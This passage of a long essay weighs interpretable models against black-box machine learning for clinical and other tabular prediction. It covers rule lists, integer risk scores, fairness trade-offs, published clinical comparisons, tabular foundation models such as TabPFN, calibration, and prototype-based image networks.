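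Rudin uses the argument to separate noisy prediction problems from those with almost no noise. Predicting whether someone will fall ill within a year is noisy because the outcome depends partly on events that no record contains. Naming the object in a photograph involves almost no noise, since a photograph of a chair always shows a chair. Complex neural networks dominate problems like this, but she thinks they cannot dominate many of the noisy ones. She accepts that the Rashomon effect may be weaker when the labels are nearly certain, so the theory gives no reason to expect that a five-line model could recognize objects in photographs.

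How random a disease's outcomes look depends on what data the hospital records, though. If it starts recording a genetic test or a scan, some outcomes that looked random may become predictable, and a complex model might then be more accurate than a simple one. Equal accuracy on today's records is therefore weak evidence that the two models would be equally accurate on richer ones.

### Readable models that led to better data

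Rudin's work on New York's electrical grid gives another reason to start with a readable model. From 2007, her team tried to predict manhole fires and explosions. The data included trouble tickets typed by dispatchers and records of underground equipment going back to the 1880s. Boosting and support vector machines, another complex method, did no better than logistic regression, and power engineers could discuss the logistic regressions with her team. Their comments helped the team correct the data and redefine the problem, which by her account improved accuracy more than any change of algorithm had.

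A comparison on a fixed data set would miss this benefit. In the pneumonia project, doctors similarly spotted a fault in what the data represented because they could read the asthma rule. Still, the grid project had no comparison group. Showing the engineers a black box's worst mistakes might have revealed many of the same faults, but nobody tried it.

### Searching for the best short model

Even if a good short model exists, someone has to find it. Rudin writes the goal as a sum to minimize, error plus $\lambda$ times size:

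$$\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1[f\text{ misclassifies case }i]+\lambda\cdot\text{size}(f)\right)$$

The size could be the number of rules in a list or the number of end points in a tree. $\lambda$ is the extra training error that the analyst will accept to make the model one unit smaller. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point, so with 1,000 training patients it must classify at least ten more of them correctly. A list of three rules with 32% error scores 0.32 + 0.03 = 0.35. A list of seven rules with 30% error scores 0.30 + 0.07 = 0.37, so the shorter list has the better (lower) score. The mathematics doesn't determine $\lambda$, so the analyst has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a shorter model.

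Minimizing this sum can be extremely slow. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, give an example with rules of the form "(fever and cough) or (chest pain and low oxygen) or (confusion and age over 65)". If a widely held conjecture in computer science is true, no efficient algorithm can reliably find such a rule, even when one exists that classifies every case correctly. But an efficient algorithm can find an accurate rule if it may use a much longer form, a list of three-part conditions such as "fever or chest pain or confusion", all of which must hold. With 20 yes-or-no variables, there are 64,000 possible conditions. The difficulty comes from requiring a readable form, because the long form can express every rule that the short one can.

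CART avoids the difficulty because it never searches for the best tree as a whole. If its tree is poor, the analyst can't tell whether a better one exists. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) describes CORELS, a program that finds the best rule list, so the analyst knows that no better rule list exists. A rule list is a series of if-then rules in which the first rule that applies to a person decides the prediction.

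CORELS starts from a set of candidate conditions, such as "male and aged 18 to 20". Over 9 billion ordered lists of five can be made from 100 conditions, so checking them all is impractical for larger problems. The program instead builds lists one rule at a time and calculates the lowest total each unfinished list could reach. Later rules can't undo an earlier rule's errors, so the errors so far plus the penalty for the rules so far set a minimum. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.01 and the best complete list found so far scores 0.35. An unfinished list with two rules that already misclassify 34% of people can't score below 0.36, so CORELS discards it, along with every longer list that begins the same way.

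Two more shortcuts save a lot of time. The program skips any rule that applies to very few people, because it can't reduce the error enough to justify a longer list. When two unfinished lists contain the same conditions in a different order, they cover the same people, so the program keeps only the more accurate one. Once it has examined or ruled out every list, the best one it found is guaranteed to be optimal for the training data and candidate conditions supplied, though it may not be accurate on new people.

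The best-known CORELS model predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. The data come from Broward County, Florida, and the journalism organization ProPublica published them during its investigation of COMPAS. The model predicts an arrest if any of these three rules applies, and otherwise predicts none:

1. The person is male and aged 18 to 20.
2. The person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences.
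3. The person has more than three prior offences.

In Angelino and colleagues' tests, CORELS lists predicted rearrest correctly in 66.5% of held-out cases, compared with 66.0% for COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. The gaps in error rates between racial groups were also similar. These results make it hard to justify COMPAS by its accuracy. They are weaker evidence that simple models match the best complex ones, because experts designed COMPAS by hand, without a machine-learning algorithm. CORELS also matched random forests on these data, which is better evidence. All of these models were wrong about a third of the time, as one would expect if rearrest is a noisy outcome.

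The short list leaves less room for data-entry errors, an advantage that test accuracy doesn't capture. Rudin points out that people make typing errors when they fill in the COMPAS survey. If each entry has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of surveys with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake, compared with about 3% of surveys with three entries.

Angelino and colleagues warn that their lists are predictive, not causal, and don't account for how much worse one kind of error might be than another. A court that used the three rules to decide whom to detain would face the same problem as a hospital that used the asthma rule to decide whom to admit.

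### Whole-number score cards

Doctors have long used scoring systems that add up a few whole-number points, such as the Apgar score for newborn babies, which dates from 1952. Experts often made these scores by judgement alone, or by fitting a logistic regression and rounding its weights. Rounding can badly distort the weights. *FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of weights of 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15, which round to 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The first variable loses its extra importance and the last three disappear.

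A program called RiskSLIM searches for the best whole numbers directly. It minimizes

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\!\left(1+e^{-y_i\sum_j b_jx_{ij}}\right)+\lambda\sum_j\mathbf 1[b_j\neq0]$$

where each weight $b_j$ must be a whole number from −10 to 10, $x_{ij}$ is the value of variable $j$ for patient $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the patient has the condition and −1 if not. The first part penalizes confident wrong predictions most heavily, and the second charges $\lambda$ for each variable used. Rudin writes that one collaborator had spent months adding, dropping and rounding variables by hand before RiskSLIM helped him with the task.

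RiskSLIM guarantees the best card if it finishes, but it can be slow. In Liu and colleagues' tests on the COMPAS data, it hit the 15-minute limit on any card with more than two variables. Their program, FasterRisk, takes minutes but doesn't guarantee the best card. It first finds a good logistic regression with few variables and decimal weights. Then it swaps variables one at a time to collect other regressions that fit almost as well. Finally, it multiplies each regression's weights by a range of numbers before rounding. Doubling the weights above gives 2.90, 1.74, 1.66, 0.94, 0.46 and 0.30, which round to 3, 2, 2, 1, 0 and 0 and preserve much more of the original pattern. The conversion from points to risk corrects for the multiplication.

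FasterRisk produces many cards for the same task, and Liu and colleagues print two that predict whether a breast lesion is malignant. Both come from the same data on patients who had biopsies, and their test AUCs are almost equal, at 0.853 and 0.859. Take a 62-year-old woman whose lesion is oval and has a circumscribed (sharply defined) margin:

| Finding | Points on card A | Points on card B | Does it apply to her? |
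|---|---|---|---|
| Oval shape | −2 | not used | yes |
| Irregular shape | +4 | +4 | no |
| Circumscribed margin | −5 | −5 | yes |
| Spiculated (spiky) margin | +2 | +2 | no |
| Age 45 or over | not used | +1 | yes |
| Age 60 or over | +3 | +3 | yes |
| **Her total** | **−4** | **−1** | |
| **Her risk** | **13.8%** | **21.9%** | |

Her doctor can do the sums by hand and see where the cards differ. Card A subtracts two points for the oval shape, which card B ignores, and card B adds a point for being over 45. But the doctor can't see which card is right about her. If a clinic recommended a further test above a risk of 20%, she would get it under card B but not under card A.

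Card A also has a fault that is easy to miss, though anyone who checks the card can find it. The card gives a risk of 71.4% for every total of 5 or more. A woman of 62 with an irregular, spiculated lesion scores 9, and the formula that Liu and colleagues use to convert points into risk gives about 90% for that total.

### When a restriction costs accuracy

Dziugaite and colleagues analysed what happens when an analyst considers only readable models, whatever "readable" means. They split a model's expected error on new cases into two parts. The approximation error is the error of the best model in the class. The estimation error is the extra error that comes from choosing a model with limited data. If $\mathcal H$ is the full class and $\mathcal H_I$ the readable part of it, then

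$$\min_{h\in\mathcal H}R(h)\ \le\ \min_{h\in\mathcal H_I}R(h)$$

where $R(h)$ is the error of model $h$ on new cases. The restriction can never lower the approximation error, because every readable model was already available in the full class. It can lower the estimation error, because a smaller class offers fewer ways to fit chance patterns.

Which model has the lower error can depend on the number of patients in the training data. Suppose, using invented numbers, that with a few hundred patients the complex class has an approximation error of 10% and an estimation error of 8%, while the readable class has 14% and 2%. The readable model then has the lower total error, at 16% against 18%. Estimation error typically shrinks with the square root of the number of patients, so with 100 times as many patients it falls to 0.8% for the complex class and 0.2% for the readable one. The complex model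 then has the lower total error, at 10.8% against 14.2%.

I think this is the most useful correction to loose versions of the Rashomon argument. A simple model might match a complex one because the true relationship is close to simple, and then the match should last. But the hospital might also have too few patients to fit anything better, so the match may not hold as it collects more records. A hospital whose two models score the same can get some idea of which explanation applies by training both on a quarter, half and all of its records and checking whether their scores diverge.

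The analysis also fits the distinction between noisy and nearly certain outcomes. When the complex class can get close to zero error, its estimation error may shrink as one over the number of cases, much faster than one over the square root of that number. A readable class that can't get close to zero error doesn't have that advantage. Dziugaite and colleagues see no contradiction between studies that find a trade-off and studies that don't, since the theory allows for both.

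### Simple rules and disadvantaged groups

A small average loss of accuracy could fall mainly on certain people. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, studied this for decisions that rank applicants and admit those at the top. In their model, a simple rule groups people by their values on some variables, ignores the rest, and gives everyone in a group the group's average score. In their example, a college stops reading essays, and disadvantaged students with excellent essays lose a way to show their ability.

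Suppose 100 applicants share a score of 60 under the simple rule, but ten disadvantaged applicants among them merit 80. If the college gives these ten their own score, they move ahead of the others, and the college can admit both stronger applicants and more disadvantaged ones. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that such an improvement is always possible when disadvantaged people are less likely to have the characteristics that lead to high scores. Sometimes it means separating out advantaged applicants who merit less than the average of those who share their score. So no simple rule of this type is the best compromise between accuracy and equity.

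They also prove that simplification creates a reason to discriminate. In their model, group membership adds nothing to the prediction when the college has complete information. If the college ignores essays, membership in the disadvantaged group becomes a clue to the quality of the unread essay, and a college that cares only about accuracy would count that membership against the applicant.

The result matters for a hospital that ranks patients for a scarce treatment. It covers decision trees and rules that drop variables, but it doesn't directly cover additive models, because their scores are not group averages. It also assumes that the true value of every combination of characteristics is known. A hospital has to estimate those values, and its estimates may be worst for small disadvantaged groups, so a more complex model might not bring the improvement proved in the theorem. Rudin and colleagues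 suggest searching the Rashomon set for the model that best meets a fairness criterion. That should help when the models in the set are varied, though the best simple model among them could still be less fair than a complex one.

### Equally good models with different explanations

When there are many good models, it is harder to learn from the one you chose. Rudin and colleagues used the same kind of scrambling test as Breiman to measure how much four of their FICO models relied on particular variables. In the table, 1.18 means that the model's loss rose by 18% when a variable was scrambled, and 1.00 means that the loss didn't change.

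| Model | Outside risk estimate | Recent credit inquiries | Share of credit limit in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 1.18 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Support vector machine | 1.15 | 1.01 | 1.12 |
| Logistic regression | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.23 |
| Additive risk model | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.00 |

The share of the credit limit in use is the most important of the three in the logistic regression and has no effect in the additive model. Both models are readable and predict about equally well. Two lenders, each using one of these models, could give a rejected applicant honest explanations that suggest quite different changes.

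Models of a single type can also perform similarly while showing different patterns. Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Rashomon Effect*, trained GAMs to predict demand for shared bicycles, using 92 combinations of settings. All the models performed comparably, but some showed smooth trends, others showed fine detail, and some left out variables. In an experiment with 108 people, a program that adapted the model to each user ended up with different versions for different users, but this didn't significantly change how well people understood the data.

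Rudin and colleagues regard the variety as an advantage. Programs can now list all the good models of certain simple types, and for the COMPAS data one produced 1,365 short trees for experts to browse. An expert can reject a tree that contradicts medical knowledge and pick another that predicts just as well. I think this helps catch errors like the asthma rule, provided the expert's knowledge is sound. But an expert with a mistaken belief can use the same list to find an accurate model that agrees with that belief.

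## Comparisons on patient records and other tabular data

In theory, a readable model should often come close to a complex one on noisy tabular data, but the theory doesn't give the size of the gap. Researchers have measured it on hundreds of data sets, and on average the best readable models score almost as well as the best complex ones. Plain logistic regression sometimes falls much further behind, though, and a small gap in AUC can still affect many patients.

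### The 2019 review of clinical studies

Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning*, collected 71 studies from 2016 and 2017 that used both logistic regression and a machine-learning method to predict the same clinical outcome. They left out studies of images and signals. The median study had 1,250 patients and 19 variables. They could calculate a difference in AUC for 282 comparisons.

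They then checked each comparison for five possible sources of bias. The most common was a faulty or unclear test procedure. The other four were differences in how the researchers had treated the two methods, such as giving them different variables or correcting for a rare outcome in only one. A comparison counted as low-risk only if it was clearly free of all five. In the 145 low-risk comparisons, the average difference in performance between machine learning and logistic regression was zero. In the other 137, machine learning performed better by an average of 0.34 on a log-odds scale. If the logistic regression had an AUC of 0.80, the machine-learning model would have an AUC of about 0.85.

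This suggests that poor comparisons explain part of machine learning's reputation. Some studies tuned their models or selected variables using all the data, including the test patients, which tends to inflate the measured performance of flexible models most. But the high-risk group also included studies that only described their methods badly, and the two groups may have covered different kinds of problem. The 0.34 is therefore not a clean measure of how much bias inflated machine learning's advantage.

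The estimated difference of zero is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.18 on the log-odds scale. If a logistic regression has an AUC of 0.80, this interval is consistent with an average machine-learning AUC from 0.77 to 0.83.

A bigger problem with using the review to choose between readable and unreadable models is that Christodoulou and colleagues counted single decision trees, which are readable, as machine learning. Trees were the most common machine-learning method in the review and did worse than the others, so they lowered the machine-learning average. Many of the logistic regressions were also probably weaker than they needed to be. Researchers had clearly checked whether a variable's effect was curved in only seven of the 71 studies, and 63 didn't report whether interactions between variables were considered. For the most common machine-learning methods,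 it was unclear in at least half of the studies how the settings were chosen. Better-built models on either side could have changed the result.

Reviews of single diseases have since found similar averages. *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy* (2025) covers models that predict which stroke patients will do badly even after doctors reopen the blocked artery. Regression models had a mean AUC of 0.83 and ranged from 0.78 to 0.87. Machine-learning models had a mean of 0.81 but ranged from 0.65 to 0.98. According to the review, small samples and overfitting may explain much of this spread.

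A small study of liver failure shows how overfitting can make a complex model look more accurate than a simpler one. In *Machine learning model for ACLF risk in decompensated cirrhosis*, a random forest had an AUC of 0.833 on the 252 training patients, against 0.776 for logistic regression. On 108 other patients, the regression did better, with an AUC of 0.724 against 0.700 for the forest. With so few patients, neither lead is reliable.

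### What a small gap means for patients

Researchers often describe two models whose AUCs differ by 0.02 as performing about equally well. An invented clinic shows what such a gap could mean in practice. Suppose that 1,000 patients come to the clinic and 100 of them are ill. A model gives each patient a score, and the scores of the ill and the healthy patients form two bell curves of equal width. If the centres of the curves are $d$ standard deviations apart, then

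$$\text{AUC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt 2}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. For an AUC of 0.90, $d$ is 1.81.

To find 90 of the 100 ill patients, the clinic sets the threshold 1.28 standard deviations below the centre of the ill patients' curve, which is 0.53 standard deviations above the centre of the healthy patients' curve. About 29.8% of the 900 healthy patients score above this threshold, which makes 268 false alarms. The same calculation for an AUC of 0.92 gives 216 false alarms.

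| | AUC 0.90 | AUC 0.92 |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients found | 90 | 90 |
| Ill patients missed | 10 | 10 |
| False alarms | 268 | 216 |
| Share of flagged patients who are ill | 25% | 29% |

The better model gives 52 fewer healthy people a false alarm. Alternatively, the clinic could use the better model, accept the same 268 false alarms, and find about 93 of the ill patients rather than 90. Whether either gain is worth giving up a readable model depends largely on what happens to the people flagged. An extra 52 false alarms may not matter much if they lead to a second blood test, but they are a serious problem if they lead to biopsies.

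Real scores rarely form two bell curves of equal width, so a model can have a higher AUC than another and still raise more false alarms at the sensitivity a clinic needs. A hospital with its own test data should therefore count the errors at its own threshold and use a conversion like this one only when a study reports nothing but AUCs.

### Tabular foundation models

The complex models in the 2019 review are no longer the strongest available. One of the main newer types is the tabular foundation model, a large neural network that its developers train in advance on millions of simulated data tables. The best known is TabPFN, from the German company Prior Labs. A hospital gives TabPFN a table of past patients with known outcomes, along with a new patient's details. The network then estimates the new patient's risk in one pass, without updating its weights to fit the hospital's data.

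This is convenient for a hospital with few records and nobody to tune a model. But the hospital gets no formula of its own to read, because each prediction depends on the network's weights and the whole table of past patients.

Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues (2026), in *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions*, tested version 2.5 of TabPFN against twelve older methods. They used twelve clinical tasks, such as predicting whether a cancer has spread or whether a patient will survive for a year, with between 788 and 139,528 patients. TabPFN did better than the best older method on two tasks and worse on ten, though most of the differences in score were within 0.02. Its median running time was 5.5 times that of the best older method. The comparison was a little unfair to TabPFN because, on each task, it was compared with whichever of the twelve older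 methods had scored highest.

The twelve older methods included logistic regression and single decision trees, but the best on every task was either gradient boosting or a random forest, so this result doesn't show that readable models are good enough. Logistic regression was at a disadvantage, though, because Shaktah and colleagues replaced missing numbers with −9. A tree can send patients with a −9 down a separate branch, but a standard logistic regression has to treat −9 as a real measurement on the same straight line as the others.

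Newer versions of TabPFN don't outperform other models on every dataset either. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), TabPFN-3 scored higher than XGBoost, a popular gradient boosting program, on data about diabetes (0.842 against 0.828) and heart disease (0.901 against 0.885). XGBoost scored higher on two large intensive-care databases, MIMIC (0.819 against 0.792) and eICU (0.792 against 0.759). So a hospital that has decided to use a black box still has to test several.

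The foundation models look stronger against logistic regression. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) reports that TabPFN-3 had a higher mean AUC than logistic regression on all 14 of its data sets about loan defaults. If the two methods were equally good and the data sets independent, the chance of TabPFN-3 winning on all 14 would be about 1 in 16,000. The study included logistic regression because lenders still use it widely, not because it was the best readable model available. A readable additive model did best on the FICO loan data, so a better readable model might also have matched TabPFN-3 on some of these data sets.

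### Tasks where logistic regression falls well behind

The same is true in medicine, where some of the gaps are large. In *Systematic evaluation of machine learning models for clinical risk prediction*, Wu, Qi and colleagues (2026) compared ten methods on eight data sets from one Chinese hospital. They split each data set into five parts, tested on each part in turn, and repeated this ten times. The table shows four of the tasks. Its last column applies the calculation from the invented clinic to each pair of AUCs, again assuming 100 ill patients in 1,000 and a sensitivity of 90%.

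| Task | Patients | Logistic regression, AUC | Best complex model, AUC | False alarms, logistic vs complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke of unknown cause, from heart ultrasound | 310 | 0.785 | 0.786 (CatBoost) | 509 vs 507 |
| Adenomyosis, a disease of the womb | 1,192 | 0.887 | 0.901 (TabPFN) | 300 vs 265 |
| Stroke of unknown cause, from laboratory tests | 289 | 0.831 | 0.887 (TabPFN) | 424 vs 300 |
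| Deep vein clots in intensive care | 789 | 0.693 | 0.777 (TabPFN) | 644 vs 523 |

The average gap across these four tasks is about 0.04, which doesn't describe any of them well. On the ultrasound data, a hospital would lose almost nothing by choosing logistic regression. On the clot data, the same choice would cause about 120 extra false alarms per 1,000 patients. Data set size doesn't explain the difference, since the two stroke tasks have nearly the same number of patients but very different gaps.

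Even on the clot data, where TabPFN had a clearly higher AUC, it wasn't useful at the thresholds the researchers used. It flagged only 8.3% of the patients with clots, compared with 0.3% for logistic regression. Lowering the threshold would catch more clots but also produce the large number of false alarms shown in the table.

Wu and colleagues didn't test a GAM or any other readable model apart from logistic regression. Their results therefore measure how much accuracy is lost by requiring logistic regression, which may be much more than is lost by requiring a readable model of any kind. In the pneumonia project, too, a set of if-then rules came much closer to the accuracy of the best neural network than logistic regression did.

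Some of the complex models did badly in this study as well, and uneven tuning may be part of the reason. The researchers searched for good settings for logistic regression and the tree ensembles, but they initially ran several specialized neural networks with default or recommended settings. One of these, TabNet, had an AUC of 0.350 on the stroke data from laboratory tests, which is worse than guessing. Reversing its ranking would have given 0.650. The researchers argue that most clinical researchers would use these networks with default settings. That makes it a reasonable product test, but it doesn't show how well the networks could do.

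### Readable models other than logistic regression

The fairest evidence on the cost of readability comes from studies that put strong readable models up against strong complex ones and tune both. Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, did this with 24 real data sets and 16 artificial ones. The real data covered health, credit, marketing and pricing. For each model, he chose the settings using only the training part of the data and then measured performance on a part he had held back. These are the averages for the real data:

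| Model | Mean AUC | Mean number of parts |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (gradient boosting) | 0.9094 | 3,051 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.9080 | 2,278 |
| XGBoost (gradient boosting) | 0.9079 | 1,674 |
| RuleFit | 0.9003 | 133 |
| Krishnamoorthy's own method | 0.9002 | 140 |

The explainable boosting machine is the type of additive model that Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia. It came within 0.0014 of the best complex model, which would mean about four extra false alarms in the invented clinic. RuleFit takes if-then rules from an ensemble of trees and adds up a small selection of them. It was about 0.009 behind LightGBM, or roughly 23 extra false alarms. The last row is the better of two versions of the method Krishnamoorthy proposed. He had a reason to want it to do well, but he reports that it trails the larger models.

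The last column is a rough measure of how much a person would have to read. Krishnamoorthy counted the end points of all the trees for the boosted trees, and every cell in the tables behind the curves for the explainable boosting machine. He didn't ask anyone to read the models. A doctor would look at each curve as a whole, so the count probably makes the explainable boosting machine look harder to follow than it is. It may also make RuleFit look easier than it is, because each of its 133 parts can be a rule with three or four conditions.

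Some of the artificial data sets show that complexity doesn't guarantee a good fit. In one, the outcome depended on only two pairs of the 100 variables. Krishnamoorthy's method had an AUC of 0.960 and XGBoost had 0.881. He had designed the method to find such pairs, so this result is weak evidence about ordinary patient records. On another artificial data set, one version of his method scored 0.710 and the other scored 0.997, because the first version's formulas couldn't represent the pattern. A readable model's performance can depend heavily on whether its form suits the problem.

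*Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared six models, including TabPFN, on small data sets where the task was to predict a number, such as a price, instead of a yes-or-no outcome. The researchers ranked the models from 1 (best) to 6 on each data set. TabPFN, a newer black box, had an average rank of 1.63; the explainable boosting machine, a readable additive model, 2.26; XGBoost, an established black box, 3.30; and linear regression, 4.33. The researchers had used TabPFN to choose the explainable boosting machine's interaction terms, which helped it somewhat. Ranks don't show how much the models differed in accuracy, so TabPFN's lead could be trivial or large.

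*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested sixteen readable methods on 216 data sets. The study shows how much these methods differ from one another, but it included no black boxes, so it can't show how much accuracy is lost by choosing a readable model. For predicting a number, explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, did best, and linear models were among the worst. For yes-or-no outcomes, explainable boosting machines had a slight lead and a simple probability method called naive Bayes did badly. The other methods had no stable order.

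Billa and colleagues also tried to predict the best method for a yes-or-no task from features of the data, such as its size and how much the two groups overlap. This didn't work, so they advise training several models and comparing them. One of the sixteen methods searches for an optimal decision tree, which Rudin considers a fairer test of readable models than CART. Its trees were much smaller than those from the ordinary tree method but slightly less accurate, and they took about 100 times as long to train. The researchers limited the final training of each model to five minutes, which may have worsened its results on the harder data sets.

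Researchers at INSEAD, a business school, and the University of Antwerp compared the best of several readable models with the best of several complex ones on 90 data sets with yes-or-no outcomes. *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?*, a popular account of the work in INSEAD Knowledge, reports that a readable model could replace a complex one "without sacrificing accuracy" on almost 70% of the data sets. The detailed results seem to show the opposite, since the best complex model beat the best readable one on 62 of the 90 data sets (68.9%). The popular account may be treating small losses of accuracy as no loss, but it doesn't explain the discrepancy.

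The sizes of the gaps are more informative than the number of wins. Using a readable model reduced accuracy only slightly on most of the 90 data sets and by a lot on a few, and on a few others the readable model was far more accurate. Noisier data sets tended to have smaller gaps, which is consistent with the theory of Semenova and colleagues. The researchers limited their readable models to at most seven rules, coefficients or tree nodes, and they didn't include a GAM. A hospital willing to read a GAM's dozen curves might lose less accuracy than it would with these models.

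These studies define "readable" differently. The INSEAD and Antwerp researchers classed a logistic regression with more than 50 coefficients as a black box. Billa and colleagues set no such limit and also counted as interpretable a method that predicts a patient's outcome from the most similar past patients. None of these studies tested whether a doctor could follow the models. The results also aren't fully independent, because Billa and colleagues, Jia and colleagues, and the INSEAD and Antwerp team all used data sets from the same public collection, the Penn Machine Learning Benchmark. Most of the comparisons also mix medical data with data from other fields.

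### Calibration and performance at other hospitals

A model with a high AUC can still give patients the wrong risks, and many comparisons don't check for this. In the 2019 review, 56 of the 71 studies didn't address calibration. Wu and colleagues reported calibration curves and Brier scores. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the actual outcome, so lower is better. TabPFN and logistic regression both scored 0.192 on the heart-ultrasound data, and TabPFN did slightly better on the adenomyosis data, with 0.124 against 0.134. But a Brier score also reflects how well a model separates ill patients from healthy ones, so it doesn't measure calibration alone.

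Calibration is hard to measure on real patients because nobody knows a patient's true risk, only whether the outcome occurred. In *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, Ebrahim (2026) therefore simulated patients whose true risks he had set. He compared three foundation models with a form of logistic regression designed to stay stable when few patients have the outcome. Before the main run, he registered his rules for judging the results.

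In 44 of the 48 main scenarios, the average error in the risks from TabPFN-3.5 was equivalent to that of the logistic regression. It was lower in the other four, which all had only 200 training patients and an outcome that affected 3% of them. Ebrahim allowed such wide margins for equivalence that, in 12 of the 48 scenarios, even a model that predicted every true risk exactly would have counted as equivalent to logistic regression. In a further 1,000 randomly chosen designs, the foundation models were better by more than the margin in 25% to 38% of cases and worse in none.

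It may matter more to a hospital that all of these models were often poorly calibrated. Ebrahim counted a model as calibrated if its predicted risks were close to the truth on average and were neither too extreme nor too moderate. With 3,000 training patients and an outcome that affected 3% of them, logistic regression and the two better foundation models met this standard in only 35% to 50% of the simulated samples. For more common outcomes, they met it in 63% to 83%. A hospital that chooses either the readable model or the complex one for its calibration could easily end up with a poorly calibrated model.

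The third foundation model, TabICLv2, did worse. Even with 3,000 training patients, it predicted an average risk of about 2.35% when the true average was 3%. Part of the problem may be a setting, fixed by its developers, that makes predictions more extreme. Few hospitals would know about this setting, but changing it removed about half of the model's error in tests with a more common outcome.

Calibration can also fail when a model moves to a hospital where the condition is more or less common. On real data, none of Ebrahim's models stayed well calibrated after such a change. Adjusting the predictions using data from 500 local patients largely restored calibration, but in his simulations, adjusting a model with only 100 local patients could make it worse. A small hospital may therefore be unable to correct an imported model of either kind.

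Few studies test for this problem. Only seven of the 71 studies in the 2019 review used any external test, and most of those tested only on later patients. All eight of Wu and colleagues' main data sets came from one hospital. They also ran the same methods on a public diabetes data set, where TabPFN again had the highest AUC. That suggests the ranking of methods carries over to other data, but it doesn't test whether a model trained at their hospital would work at another.

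Even very large studies sometimes don't test their models on outside data. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a 2026 review of models for heart surgery, describes a study that used records of 227,087 UK patients to predict deaths in hospital. Machine learning reached an AUC of about 0.83, against about 0.82 for EuroSCORE II, an established risk score. The researchers tested the new models only on patients from the same registry that supplied the training data, which probably favoured those models slightly.

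The small gap in the heart surgery study is still useful evidence, because with more than 200,000 patients it can hardly be due to a shortage of data. But the new models used only variables that EuroSCORE II also uses, and a complex model might gain more from fuller records, such as repeated blood tests or readings taken during the operation.

In *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that comparing the two distracts from the quality of the data. They write that no method is best everywhere and that a better algorithm can't repair missing or inaccurate records. They also worry that predictions are unstable, since the same method trained on a different sample of the same size might give the same patient quite a different risk. They cite a review in which 73% of the logistic regression models had fewer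 patients than the recommended minimum, and a study in which random forests needed more than 20 times as many patients with the outcome, per variable, as logistic regression.

That is a good reason for a hospital with few records to start with a simple model. The broader claim that better data would help more than a better model is plausible but harder to establish. Rudin's experience with New York's electrical grid supports it, but Hu and colleagues don't cite an experiment that improved the data in one project and the model in another and compared the gains. A hospital also has to choose a model for the records it already has. On Wu and colleagues' clot data, every model learned from the same imperfect records, and the AUCs of logistic regression and TabPFN still differed by 0.084.

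## Medical images, signals and text

A short rule can refer to a patient's age or blood pressure, but a chest X-ray has no named variables. Researchers often shrink an X-ray to 224 by 224 pixels before a network processes it, which leaves 50,176 brightness values. No value has medical meaning by itself, and nearly all of them change if the patient stands a centimetre further left. A single voltage in a recording of brain waves is just as uninformative. Words have meanings, but they can mislead without their context, since "pneumonia" also appears in "no sign of pneumonia".

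Deep networks handle this by combining neighbouring values into edges, textures and larger shapes over many layers. The network learns which combinations to use during training, and nobody can read them off the weights. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) note in *Concept Bottleneck Models* that ordinary neural networks soon outperformed early image classifiers that relied on human-chosen features, which led people to see a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

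Simple models can still do well on text when it contains the answer. *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used a logistic regression on single words and pairs of words to identify X-ray reports that mentioned pneumonia. The model had an AUC of 0.95 on 122 held-out reports, but a radiologist had already made the diagnosis in those reports. The researchers used a deep network to diagnose pneumonia from the X-rays themselves.

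A hospital that wants a readable model for images therefore needs a network in which people can inspect at least some of the steps. These networks come in two main designs.

### How a prototype network compares images

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced ProtoPNet, the first of the part-matching networks that Rudin favours for images. She was one of the researchers. They explained it with photographs of 200 species of bird, and the calculation goes like this:

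1. Ordinary image-recognition layers turn the photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell holds a list of a few hundred numbers that summarizes one patch of the photograph.
2. The network stores ten prototypes for each species. A prototype is also a list of numbers, and during training the program sets it equal to the list for a patch of a real training photograph. It can therefore display the prototype as a picture, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow.
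3. The network measures the distance $d$ between each prototype and each of the 49 cells, converts it into a similarity score, and keeps the highest score for each prototype.
4. It multiplies these scores by weights and adds them up to get a total for each species.

The similarity score is

$$s=\log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. In one photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, the best match for the clay-coloured sparrow's head scored 3.954, and the best match for the head of a similar species, Brewer's sparrow, scored 1.447. Ignoring $\epsilon$, these correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31.

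Training moves patches closer to prototypes of their own species and further from those of other species. The program makes its prediction by comparing patches with prototypes, whereas a saliency map is drawn afterwards by a separate method to show which pixels mattered.

### Mammograms and brain waves

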